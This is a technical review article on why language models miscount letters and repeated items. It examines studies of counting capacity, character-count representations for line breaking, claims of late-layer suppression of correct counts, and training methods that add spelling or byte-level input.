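|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89–100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 96–114 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 101–103 |
| o3 | 103 | 101–103 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152 | 152–159 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 159–179 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 209–216 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 | 328–341 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 320 | 370–424 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | 348–370 |

Every model's capacity was below about 820 items, far short of the length of text that many of these models accept. Newer models do not consistently count further than older ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as o3, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored much lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the symbol or the separator could raise or lower a model's capacity severalfold, so a score on one kind of row does not measure a model's general ability to count.

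Past their limits, models often answered with round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, made its first error at 27 items and soon settled on 60, then on 100 for longer rows.

Written reasoning didn't help much here. Across 77 pairs of the same model with and without reasoning, it left the median capacity unchanged. Dai and Fan suggest that identical symbols give a model no way to tie a number it has written to a particular item. Different words make this possible, which may be why listing the items worked so well for Ait Hou and colleagues. Shan and colleagues also found that reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points when models counted distinct records in a text.

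#### Evidence that models use a running count

Dai and Fan used activation patching as well as probing. They copied the hidden states of the last 8 to 12 items in one row into another row with a different count, leaving the text unchanged. gpt-oss-20b then continued counting from exactly the copied number in 10 of 13 new cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Copying states from a row with the same count changed nothing.

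These models therefore use a count stored in their hidden states at least some of the time. The copied states also carry information about position, but Dai and Fan tested whether models represent count and position separately. In rows that mixed a target symbol with others, the researchers could read the number of targets and the total length along nearly perpendicular directions.

The models were much worse at counting in these mixed rows. When they answered immediately, they were right only 10% to 48% of the time, even at counts well within their capacity when the symbols were identical. As with the apples and the banana, having to pick out the target items makes counting considerably harder, even though every item is visible.

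#### What this means for letter counts

These studies show that letter-counting errors can have causes unrelated to letters. A model can receive every item as a visible token, represent the count fairly accurately, and still output the wrong number. This explanation is especially plausible for long strings of letters, since many models also miscount ten or fifteen whole words.

A general weakness at counting explains errors on "strawberry" less well, because the word has only three r's. Shan and colleagues tested 12 groups of models on texts of about 1,000 tokens with records scattered through them. Without written reasoning, the models' median accuracy was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Most models can therefore count three visible items, even among other text.

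A better control would replace each letter with a whole word but keep the targets in the same positions. For "strawberry", the model could count "red" in "sun, tree, red, ant, wall, bird, egg, red, red, yard", where "red" appears in the same three positions as the r's. If it failed here too, poor knowledge of spelling would not be needed to explain the errors. Shin and Kaneko made a similar but less closely matched comparison. The models they tested counted words in a sentence almost perfectly but often miscounted letters in a word, so difficulty with counting alone explains only a small part of the letter-counting errors.

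### Breaking lines without seeing characters

Much of the text that models learn from, including source code, emails and court rulings, has a maximum line width. To predict where a line ends, a model must work out how many characters the line already contains, although it receives only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, examines how the company's own model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

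In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide. The current line has 42 characters, and the next word would be "aluminum", which needs ten more with its leading space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the model should start a new line. To do this, it needs to represent roughly how long each token is, but not which letters the token contains.

Gurnee and colleagues also rewrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model adapted to every width and, by the third line, predicted the line breaks with high probability.

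#### From token lengths to a character count

Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters starting from the token embeddings, which encode how many characters each token has. Token length was a confound for the letter probes, but the model needs it for this count.

Attention heads in the first layer turn these lengths into a rough position in the line. Each head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens and then spreads its attention over the tokens that follow. The attention remaining on the line break indicates how many tokens have passed, and the head multiplies that number by about four, the average number of characters per token. Suppose, for illustration, that a head attends to the line break for 4 tokens and then spreads its attention over the next 8. Its estimate is about 16 characters at first and about 48 once it no longer attends to the line break. The head then adjusts the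 estimate up or down if the tokens are longer or shorter than average.

No single head gives a precise count, but their sum does much better. Five heads in the first layer together reach an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

#### A count on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions account for 95% of the variation among them. Ten components cover the curve, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65.

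If the model represented 150 counts along a straight line, either the largest would need a very large vector or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. A curve avoids this problem and also lets the model compare two counts by rotation. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count so that each point lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes the match strongest when the line of text is nearly full. The combined output of several heads with different offsets indicates how many characters are left.

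Later layers compare this remainder with the length of the word the model is about to write. The model represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

#### Tests of whether the model uses the count

Three experiments support this account. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that hold the count from an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break but hardly changed elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random dimensions.

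The second experiment changed the count directly. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the hidden state a with

a′ = a − (average for 42 characters) + (average for c characters)

and tried different values of c. They did this at the last two tokens, in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model started a new line. The text and its tokens stayed the same throughout, so the model must use the count in its hidden states to make this decision.

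In the third experiment, the researchers looked for text that would interfere with the counting heads. In files that record changes to code, the symbols "@@" can mark a place from which to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the prose example, the heads attended to it as well as to the earlier line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted the next line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a moderate effect. Pairs that received more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

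#### What training rewards

Subword input therefore does not prevent a model from computing with quantities measured in characters. Models probably learn to break lines because training rewards it directly. In fixed-width text, the line break is itself a token to predict, and a model that counts characters better will predict it better. Earlier research cited by Gurnee and colleagues found that even models with 70 million parameters learn to predict line breaks. However, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up study, reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts them.

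Letter counts seldom help predict the next token the way lengths do, because few sentences continue differently depending on how many r's a word contains. They also require more of the model, because a token has one length but a separate count for every letter, and an approximate length is often good enough. Probes trained to read Claude's character count were typically off by about five characters, which matters only near the end of a line, whereas an error of one r in "strawberry" always makes the answer wrong.

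## Correct letter counts inside models that answer wrongly

Most models can count three visible words, so their errors on "strawberry" need another explanation. A model might compute the right letter count and still output a different number. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, an April 2026 preprint, Datta and colleagues claim that this is what usually happens when models miscount. On their account, the early and middle layers hold the right count, but a few components near the output suppress it so that a wrong count ranks higher. If so, a wrong answer would not be evidence that the model lacks character information.

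The paper gives fairly good evidence that the models encode the correct count, especially when considered alongside other studies. Its evidence that late layers suppress the count is much weaker, mainly because of how the prompts for each test were chosen.

### Answers that ignore the word

Datta and colleagues tested base models from three families on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is": LLaMA (3 and 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion) and Gemma-2 (2 and 9 billion). The correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

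The Qwen and Gemma models answered 1 for the great majority of words, while LLaMA spread its answers almost evenly over the possible counts. Datta and colleagues suggest that the preference for 1 comes from ordinary text, where a letter usually occurs only once in a word.

Qwen and Gemma also did worse on vowels than on consonants, on letters at the start or end of a word than on letters in the middle, and on words with more tokens. Always answering 1 would produce all of these differences, so they may not reflect how the models process spelling. A letter at both ends of a word occurs at least twice, so a model that always answers 1 gets every such case wrong. A letter that occurs three times is also more likely to fall at one of the ends than a letter that occurs once. Vowels repeat more often than consonants, and words with more tokens tend to be longer and have more repeated letters. LLaMA's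 accuracy stayed near chance for both vowels and consonants and at every letter position, as expected from evenly spread answers.

The instruction-tuned versions mostly alternated between 1 and 2 and got about 40% right. If Datta and colleagues used the full set of prompts, the standard error is only about half a percentage point, so the answers carry some information about the count, though they call the result close to random. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct kept answering 1 and did slightly better than the others. Datta and colleagues attribute this to 1 being the most common count in natural words, but that can't be the reason on a balanced test, where always answering 1 is right exactly a third of the time.

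### What the probes recover

The base models' answers hardly depend on the word, so evidence for a correct internal count has to come from the hidden states. Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter of the alphabet to predict how many times that letter occurs. They compared three positions in Qwen2.5-3B.

| Position of the hidden state | Accuracy, averaged over letters |
|---|---|
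| Individual tokens of the word | Above 90% in the early layers |
| Last token of the word | Above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt, where the model answers | Below 80% |

At the word's last token, accuracy was above 80% in most layers of the other models too. High scores were not limited to a few easy letters. In words with several tokens, the last-token result suggests that the model has already added up the letters of the earlier tokens. Single-token words do not test adding, because their first two positions in the table are the same.

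The correct count could be read from inside the model whether or not the model answered correctly. Datta and colleagues treat this as central evidence that the model has the count but fails to use it. But a model that always answers 1 is right whenever the count is 1, so there is little reason to expect it to encode letters better when it answers correctly than when it answers wrongly.

The probes also had an easier task than the model. A probe trained for p always predicts the number of p's, while the model has to work out from the prompt which letter to count. High probe accuracy at the end of the word therefore does not show whether the model can select the count it needs. Acharya and colleagues came closer to testing this with probes that had to predict the count for whichever letter the question was about.

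#### The missing control

Datta and colleagues did not run a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, in which a probe has to learn random labels. They argue that such tasks detect memorisation and that their design already rules it out. No word or token in the probes' training data appears in the test data, and each probe is a single linear layer with no added constant, so it has little capacity to memorise.

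This answers the worry about memorisation well. If the training and test sets share no words, a probe trained on random labels could only score at chance, so the standard control would reveal little about memorisation. But controls also show how accurate a probe can be without reading the letters, and the paper's argument does not address this.

One concern is that balancing the answers over the whole set does not balance them for each letter. Hardly any English words contain two q's, so a probe for q that always gave 1 would be right nearly every time unless the researchers corrected for this. An average of 80% over all letters could mix impressive scores for e with trivial ones for q. A probe trained on shuffled counts would learn the most common count for its letter, so its accuracy would provide the missing baseline.

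Word length is another concern, because longer words have more room for repeated letters. The safeguards Datta and colleagues list in defence of their probes do not include matching words for length.

Length alone is unlikely to explain scores above 80%, because it predicted the count much less well in the study by Acharya and colleagues. The results in the table, along with the probes in that study and in *SubTokenTest*, make it likely that many models encode letter counts to some extent, though the exact accuracies are hard to interpret.

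### Following the answer through the layers

To find out where the right count loses, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens. A model's output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = e^logit(token) ÷ sum of e^logit over all tokens.

The logit difference compares the right number with a wrong one:

logit difference = logit(right) − logit(wrong) = log P(right) − log P(wrong).

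The sum over all tokens cancels out, so this measure depends only on the two numbers being compared. It is positive when the model prefers the right number. For their layer-by-layer analysis, Datta and colleagues tracked a probability gap, which widens when a wrong answer gains probability or the right one loses it:

probability gap = P(wrong) − P(right).

They averaged the gap over about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly and found that it widened towards the end of the network. In the final layer, the probability of the model's default answer rose by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B and 7% in LLaMA-3.2-3B, with large differences between prompts. They then estimated how much individual components suppressed the right answer.

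| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, second-to-last layer | 4% | Negligible |
| Attention heads, last layer | 9% | 0.2% |
| Feed-forward network, last layer | 8% | 7.5% |

Datta and colleagues call these components a negative circuit, meaning a part of the network that weakens correct signals in favour of wrong outputs that are more likely.

#### Selecting the wrong answers

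The analysis used only prompts the model answered wrongly, so the wrong number had to score higher than the right one at the output. At the input, the hidden state at the answer position is just the embedding of the prompt's last token, "is". That embedding is the same for every word, so it cannot favour the right count. The gap in scores therefore had to develop between input and output, whatever caused the error.

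This can be misleading. Suppose a model has no information about letters, and its final layer moves 30 percentage points of probability to the answer 1 for every word, taking 15 points each from 2 and 3.

| True count | Change in the right answer's probability | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +30 points | Right |
| 2 | −15 points | Wrong |
| 3 | −15 points | Wrong |

The final layer only adds a fixed bias toward the answer 1, and the model never had a correct count for it to suppress. The layer appears to suppress the right answer by 15 points on the prompts the model gets wrong, but the average change over all prompts is zero.

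Selecting only prompts with wrong answers can also produce the LLaMA result, even though LLaMA has no fixed default. If the last layer adds random noise to the scores, the noise will raise the right number's score on some prompts and lower it on others. Prompts with wrong answers will include more of those where the noise lowered it, so their average will show a drop even though the layer has no tendency to lower the right number's score.

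#### Late gaps without late changes of mind

The probability gap tends to grow late because the logit lens often gives number tokens very little probability in middle layers, which makes the gap between any two of them tiny there. The layer where the gap opens may therefore not show whether an error arises in the middle of the network or at the end.

Suppose a wrong number's logit is 1 higher than the right number's at every layer. If the two numbers together have 1% of the probability in a middle layer, their probabilities differ by about 0.5 percentage points there. If they have 90% in the last layer, the difference is about 42 points. The probability gap has grown roughly ninetyfold, even though the logit difference and the odds between the two numbers have not changed.

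Some evidence suggests that models generally prepare number answers late. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), the revised version of Dai and Fan's counting study, identified a set of directions that carries numerical answers to the output. The answer appeared in these directions at nearly the same depth whether the model was counting, copying a number from the prompt or retrieving one. A late rise in a wrong number is therefore not specific to counting.

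#### Prompts chosen without regard to the answer

A fairer test would include both right and wrong answers. Garcia (2026) reports one for Qwen3-8B in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, though the model counted animals in a short passage rather than letters. Across 500 prompts, the top number under the logit lens was correct most often at layer 26 of 36, in 41.6% of cases, compared with 38.6% at the final layer.

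The late layers therefore reduced the model's accuracy by about 3 points, or 15 prompts out of 500. The cause of Qwen3-8B's failures on the other 58% of prompts had mostly taken effect by layer 26. The right number ranked first among the 20 numbers compared in 15.5 of the 36 layers on average when the model answered correctly, but in only 2.4 when it answered wrongly, close to the 1.8 expected from picking at random.

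If late suppression were the main cause of these errors, the correct number should rank first through many layers before being overtaken near the end, but this rarely happened. The result does not rule out suppression in letter counting, which involves different models and prompts. The same analysis would be easy to run on all 10,000 letter prompts.

The logit lens can also miss a count that the model encodes in a form the output layer doesn't decode. In the same study, linear probes recovered the number of animals from the hidden states almost perfectly (R² above 0.99). Garcia therefore agrees with Datta and colleagues that the model encodes the count, but gives a different reason why the model doesn't express it.

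### Patching runs that succeed

The other causal evidence comes from activation patching. Datta and colleagues ran each model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted version with a different word, a different letter or both. They copied activations from the normal run into the corrupted one to see which restored the right answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, they averaged the results over 1,000 prompt pairs.

Information about the word and the letter moved to later positions from the middle layers onwards. No attention head had a consistently strong effect. Copying most heads restored less than 5% of the model's performance, and these effects were scattered over many layers. Copying one head, which Datta and colleagues place in the final layer, made performance 10% to 15% worse, which they take as support for suppression.

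But the patching covered only pairs for which the model favoured the right count, so the head worked against the right answer in runs where the model still favoured it. To explain errors, the head would have to work against the right answer more strongly in the runs that fail, and this selection excludes those runs. In a model that nearly always answers 1, most successful runs probably involve words where the count is 1, so the patching may partly trace how the model produces its default answer.

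The logit-lens and patching results thus come from different sets of prompts, one selected for failures and the other for successes, so they can't confirm each other as two tests on the same prompts could.

#### Components that lower a correct answer in normal use

Late components often lower the score of the leading answer even when nothing goes wrong. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model as it completed facts it knew, such as which sport a player is known for. Late feed-forward networks tended to lower the score of the token the model was about to output. They lowered it strongly when attention layers had raised it strongly, and less when the researchers removed an attention layer.

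*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found something similar in single neurons of Pythia-160M. The last feed-forward network as a whole almost always supported the answer, but some of its neurons worked against the answer on ordinary text. A component that reduces support for the right count by a few percent may therefore do the same on every prompt, including those the model answers correctly.

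### Counts that don't reach the output

Two of the findings fit a simpler explanation, that too little information about the count reaches the prompt's last token, where the model answers. The probes were least accurate at that token, and patching revealed no strong route to it from the word. Datta and colleagues raise this explanation themselves, describing moderate information loss along the way and suggesting that the scattered heads may combine the information only weakly. If so, the late layers may fall back on a default because the signal for the right count is weak.

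Incomplete transfer and suppression could both occur. But the error arises in a different part of the network in each case, and only suppression requires the model to have favoured the right count at some point.

Garcia proposes a third explanation, in which the count reaches the final hidden state but the output layer cannot convert it into the right digit. The output layer computes each digit's logit as a weighted sum of the final hidden state's entries, using a separate row of weights for each digit. In Qwen3-8B, the directions that probes used to decode the count were almost perpendicular to these rows, with cosines of at most 0.032, compared with about 0.013 for random directions. In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues reach the same diagnosis for single-digit counts and report that a small correction to the output weights improved accuracy by up to 80% across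 six models.

To test the explanation, Garcia retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9 in Qwen3-8B. When the model had to choose among these digits, its accuracy rose from 49.3% to 98.0% at counting characters and from 13.7% to 60.7% at counting animals.

The result for characters suggests that the late layers do not erase the count, but it is weaker evidence about the cause of the errors than it appears. Nine rows of weights trained on the final hidden state are a linear probe with nine possible answers. Like any successful probe, they show that the count can be read from that state, but not that the original rows fail because they point in the wrong direction.

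One of Garcia's results is evidence against that conclusion. On varied everyday prompts, such as a description of a visit to a park, Qwen3-8B counted correctly 88.7% of the time, although the cosines were just as small (0.015). The model could write up to 15 tokens on those prompts, so the comparison with the other tests is not exact. Still, if the model can count well when the directions are nearly perpendicular, their being perpendicular is not enough to explain why it counts badly elsewhere.

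These studies all find that probes can recover a count that the model does not output, but their explanations conflict. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a study of image models trained to count objects, uses probes and patching to test separately what can be read from a hidden state and what affects the output. Studies of letter counting need to test the two separately as well.

### Separating suppression from a default guess

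The most direct experiment would remove the effect of the suspected late components and measure accuracy on all 10,000 prompts, not just those the model gets wrong. If these components override a correct count, accuracy should rise well above a third. If they only supply a default answer to a model that has no usable count, removing them will change which number it guesses, but accuracy will stay near a third.

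Testing on every prompt matters because any change in a model's default answer will correct some errors. A model that switches from always answering 1 to always answering 2 gets every word with two occurrences right and every word with one occurrence wrong. Testing only on prompts the model originally got wrong would count the new correct answers but miss the new errors. Ait Hou and colleagues ran into this problem when they weakened a late network in Qwen2.5-32B, which corrected some list counts but made more than twice as many correct ones wrong.

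A simple way to remove the late layers is to stop early and read the answer from a middle layer, which has worked in other tasks. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) prompted models with incorrectly labeled examples and found that stopping early improved their answers. Removing only the late attention heads gave almost the full improvement, while removing the feed-forward networks helped much less. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that stopping early also beat running the full model on most datasets when the prompt contained harmful context.

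Late layers can therefore override better answers from earlier ones. In those experiments, though, the prompt contained something wrong for the late layers to copy. A bare question about the p's in "apple" does not, so the result may not apply there. Venkatesh switched off late networks that introduced wrong counts of repeated words, but no wrong answer became right. Replacing one network's output with an average worked better.

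If stopping early failed to improve the answer, that would not prove the count was unusable, because a middle layer may hold the right count in a form that only later layers convert into a number. Removing single components leaves more of this conversion intact, but McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer, a later one often compensated for part of the lost effect. A fair test would therefore use several removal methods and apply each to unrelated components for comparison.

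A second experiment could test whether the count reaches the answer position too weakly. Researchers would take the average hidden state at that position for words with three p's, subtract the average for words of the same length with one p, and add the difference when the model processes a new word with one p. This resembles how Gurnee and colleagues changed a model's count of the characters in a line. If the probability of 3 rises, and rises more than the probability of 2, the model can use the count at that position. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* reports that counts of repeated items can be extracted from one context and transferred to another.

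The explanations predict different results in the two experiments.

| Explanation | Late components removed | Count strengthened at the answer position |
|---|---|---|
| Late layers suppress a correct count | Accuracy well above a third | Late layers may cancel the change |
| Too little of the count arrives, so a default wins | Accuracy slightly above a third | Answers move with the count |
| The later layers cannot read the count, so a default wins | Accuracy near a third | Answers hardly change |

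More than one explanation could be true of the same model. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested whether models handle phrases like "not open source" by suppressing the excluded answer or by building up a suitable one. It found that models do both, but that building up a suitable answer matters more. That study looked for each process separately, whereas Datta and colleagues infer suppression from a measure that also rises when a wrong answer gains support.

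### The claim that larger models do no better

Datta and colleagues also conclude that neither scale nor instruction tuning solves the problem, and that both can make it worse. They infer that the failure is structural because the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same defaults and the same late widening of the gap as those with 2 to 3 billion.

A comparison between two groups of small models can't support such a general claim. All of these models date from 2024, and Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to much larger systems. They point out that GPT-4 has also done poorly on letter tasks unless it writes out its reasoning. But GPT-4o usually counted a given letter correctly in Uzan and Pinter's benchmark, so not all larger models perform near chance.

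The measures could also miss improvement within the tested range. When a model gives the same answer for nearly every word, its accuracy stays at a third even if its internal count becomes more precise. The probability gap may get worse at the same time, because if a larger model is more confident in the answer 1, its gap is wider on every word where 1 is wrong.

The claim also applies only to answers from a single forward pass. In Garcia's instruction-tuned version of the task, Qwen3-8B rarely began its reply with a digit, and its first token was the right answer just 22% of the time. It usually began with a marker that opens its written reasoning. When Garcia let the model continue, it reached the right count 91% of the time. A test that scores only the first token would record most of those correct counts as failures.

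## Adding character information during training

Late suppression, weak transfer and an output layer that cannot read the count would all explain why a model with letter information answers wrongly, but not why a model that never learned about letters does. Several studies have addressed the possibility that models lack this information by giving them more of it during training. If missing information causes the failures, supplying it should remove them.

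As with separate letter tokens, an improvement would not show whether the original model lacked the spellings or only had trouble using them. If there were no improvement, that would again suggest a problem with counting or output, unless the model had not learned to use the added information. Evidence that a model lacks the spellings has to come mostly from models that receive no such help, especially from how long they take to learn.

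### Learning to spell random words

Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (*The Strawberry Problem*, 2025) trained small models from scratch on invented words to study when letter skills appear. Each vocabulary had 256 to 32,768 words, which were random strings of letters, all of the same length (four, six or eight letters). Each word was a single token, and individual letters and digits had their own tokens.

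Each training example paired a 16-word sentence with one of 19 tasks. Seven tasks operated on whole words, such as reversing their order. The other 12 involved letters, such as removing every r or writing the whole sentence backwards. An altered word no longer matched its token, so the model had to write it letter by letter. None of the tasks was to count letters.

Cosma and colleagues compared standard models with versions that had a character module, a one-layer network that reads each token's letters and their positions. The main model can attend to the letters of the current and earlier tokens, but it still reads and writes ordinary tokens. The table shows the training step at which accuracy on the letter tasks passed 0.5% for four-letter words.

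| Words in vocabulary | Parameters | Standard model | With character module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10 million | Not by 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 | 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 10 million | Not by 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 16,384 | 45 million | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 150 million | 110,000 | 45,000 |

The standard models learned the word tasks easily, but their accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. Larger vocabularies and longer words delayed the rise. With 8,192 words, the smallest standard model had not reached 0.5% accuracy after each word had appeared about 94,000 times. Some of the delay may come from a very low learning rate, but the models with the module used the same rate.

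The module has only about 1 million parameters, and making it smaller hardly changed the results, so the improvement probably comes from access to letters rather than extra capacity. Cosma and colleagues conclude that the module makes the timing independent of vocabulary size. In the table, this is true only of the 45-million-parameter model. The other two took 1.4 and 2.3 times as long with the larger vocabulary.

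### Whether the spellings were absent

These results are the best evidence that a model can lack character information for much of its training, because the design removes most other explanations of failure. The token embeddings start out random and the spellings are random too, so the model can learn a spelling only from training. It also trains on the tasks themselves, and it can write one letter at a time with its earlier letters as input. It learns to rearrange whole words, so it can follow similar instructions that don't require letters. A model that had learned the spellings would seldom fail under these conditions, so failure here is much stronger evidence of missing character information than a miscount of the letters in "strawberry".

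However, Cosma and colleagues measured only task accuracy and counted an answer as correct only if the whole output was right. This can hide partial knowledge. If a model has an independent probability p of spelling each word correctly, it will reverse a 16-word sentence correctly with probability p¹⁶.

| Words spelled correctly | Sentences reversed correctly |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002% |
| 72% | 0.5% |
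| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 85% |

A model could therefore learn spellings steadily while its accuracy appeared to jump, and it might have learned nearly three quarters of them before it passed the threshold. Cosma and colleagues cite earlier work in which softer measures began to rise at the same point as exact-match scores, but they report only exact-match scores for their own results.

Cosma and colleagues report no probes, but training them on the token embeddings from before the jump would show how much character information the models already encoded. The random vocabulary would make this an unusually clean test, because its words are all the same length and have no meaning or grammatical class that could reveal their letters.

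It is also unclear how well the late start carries over to ordinary language models. Random words lack the indirect cues that Sato and Sasano found in normal text, such as word endings and the patterns left by merge rules. But these models practised letter tasks throughout training, and ordinary text seldom spells words out. The Pythia models that Ciaccio and colleagues tested began to recognise parts of words after at most 1 billion tokens of ordinary text, which is early in the training of a modern model.

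Cosma and colleagues repeated their tasks with sentences from Wikipedia and the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2. The standard model never learned the letter tasks, while the one with the character module did much better. The standard model's failure may be due to vocabulary size rather than the use of natural text, because these tokenizers have about 50,000 and 32,000 tokens, and the small standard model had already failed with 8,192 random words.

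### Mutual information and percolation

Cosma and colleagues explain the slow learning in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a word's context x and its spelling c, it is

I = average of log [P(x, c) ÷ (P(x) × P(c))].

They argue that this is close to zero in text because people have no reason to mention which letters a word contains. They compare spellings to common-sense facts, which everyone knows and few people write down.

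The formula doesn't express this argument well. If a word and its spelling determine each other, as the paper assumes, then context that reveals something about the word also reveals something about the spelling. "She spread butter on the" makes "bread" likely, and so also the letters b, r, e, a and d. Models can predict words from context in natural text, so the mutual information between context and spelling must be well above zero. The informal argument is more convincing. When a model receives "bread" as a single number, that number rarely appears together with the word's letters.

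To explain the sudden rise, they use percolation theory, as *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) did for models learning which properties belong to which concepts. Imagine a point for every token and every letter, and a line between a token and a letter once the model has learned that the token contains it. As random lines accumulate, they form small separate clusters until they reach a critical number, when most of the points join into one large cluster. Cosma and colleagues predict that the letter skills emerge after a number of steps proportional to

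√(number of tokens × letters per token).

Doubling the vocabulary should then delay the skills by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. The two larger standard models in the table took 1.44 and 1.36 times as long, close to this prediction. If each word had to appear a fixed number of times, the models would have taken twice as long.

But the match in timing doesn't establish the mechanism. When spellings are random, learning the letters of one word doesn't help predict the letters of another, so joining the clusters would not supply missing spellings. Cosma and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that learning spellings is no different in kind from learning the properties of concepts.

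### Adding spelling to the token embedding

Rabe and colleagues tested a simpler method, called spelling bee embeddings, on general language modelling as well as spelling. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an unaccented English letter takes up one. They gave each of the 256 possible bytes a learned vector and combined the vectors for a token's first 16 bytes with its usual embedding:

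new embedding = ½ × [token vector + (sum of rotated byte vectors) ÷ α],

where α keeps the two parts about equally large. The rotation depends on a byte's place in the token, so "bat" and "tab" have different sums. Each r in "berry" also adds to the sum. The embedding therefore contains information about the presence, count and position of letters by design.

Rabe and colleagues trained models with 44 million to 816 million parameters, with and without the added spelling, on the same text in the same order. The method doesn't lengthen the sequence and adds almost no computation, so this comparison isolates the effect of spelling much better than one between different architectures. The models with added spelling needed about 8% less computation to reach the same test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. At the largest size, they did better on 16 of 19 general benchmarks,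 but many of the scores were close to zero or to what guessing would give. The largest gain was from 13% to 30%, on a Korean multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing would score 25%.

Correct spelling accounts for only part of the lower loss, as their comparisons at the largest size show.

| Addition to the token embedding | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.912 |
| The token's spelling | 2.897 |
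| Its letters without their order | 2.899 |
| The spelling of a random other token | 2.901 |
| Its first letter only | 2.907 |

Giving each token the wrong spelling still produced almost three quarters of the improvement in loss, which Rabe and colleagues call surprising. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that not knowing spellings makes models worse at predicting text. Itzhak and Levy's result also casts doubt on that explanation, since starting a model with spelling-aware embeddings did not improve its word prediction.

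Their spelling test is more relevant to letter counting. Given three solved examples, the largest model with added spelling counted a given letter correctly 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the standard model. The model with added spelling was also more accurate at naming the letter in a given position (16.2% versus 10.3%). Neither model ever reversed a word correctly, and both usually wrote the word forwards.

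Easier access to letters thus helped with counting, but the model with spelling in its embeddings still miscounted nearly three times in four. Unless each count was the correct answer about equally often, always giving the most common count would probably have scored higher. Because the letters are available at the input, most of the remaining errors probably come from matching letters, adding up the matches or outputting the total. When Rabe and colleagues asked both models about "strawberry", the standard model answered 2 and the other answered 3, but one question is little evidence.

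*StochasTok* (2025) describes a method that splits the same text into tokens in different ways during pretraining, without changing the embeddings. Models trained this way reportedly learned more about spelling, as Kaushal and Mahowald's explanation predicts.

### Models that read bytes

A more radical change is to drop subword tokens and train a model on bytes. In English, such a model receives every letter separately, so it can spell a word by copying its input. But a subword token covers about four bytes, so a byte-level model processes a sequence about four times as long and uses more computation for the same text. Published models also differ in how much text they were trained on and whether that training included letter tasks.

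Edman and Fraser (2026) kept the data the same in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*. They trained 12-layer models from scratch on 1 billion words, then trained them on 500 examples of each type of task in CUTE, the benchmark of letter and word tasks. They used these examples either alone or in a mix with 99% ordinary text.

| Model | CUTE, practice alone | CUTE, mixed practice | Training speed |
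|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes throughout | 94.0% | 31.2% | 1.0 |
| Bytes, with ten word-level layers | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.2 |
| The same, with byte-level attention | 64.0% | 23.9% | 1.3 |
| Subword | 35.5% | 23.1% | 2.2 |

With larger models trained on 4 billion words, the byte-level model scored 97.5% after practice alone, and the subword model scored 46.4%. The two models did not use equal computation, but the smaller subword model did slightly better on general benchmarks.

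The model in the second row of the table reads and writes bytes, but it scored below the subword model. Its ten middle layers update only one position per word, which makes it faster. Letting attention in those layers work on every byte raised its score to 64%. A larger model with a similar design reached 91.6%, so the design can learn these tasks, but at the smaller scale, having the letters in the input did not ensure that the model could use them.

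In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters after fine-tuning them on tasks like those in CUTE. The byte-level models scored over 99% at every size, while the subword models' scores rose with size from 69.9% to 80.8%. They describe the amount of text as approximately matched, but by their own formula, a method they used only for the byte-level models raises exposure to text by a factor of 1.9.

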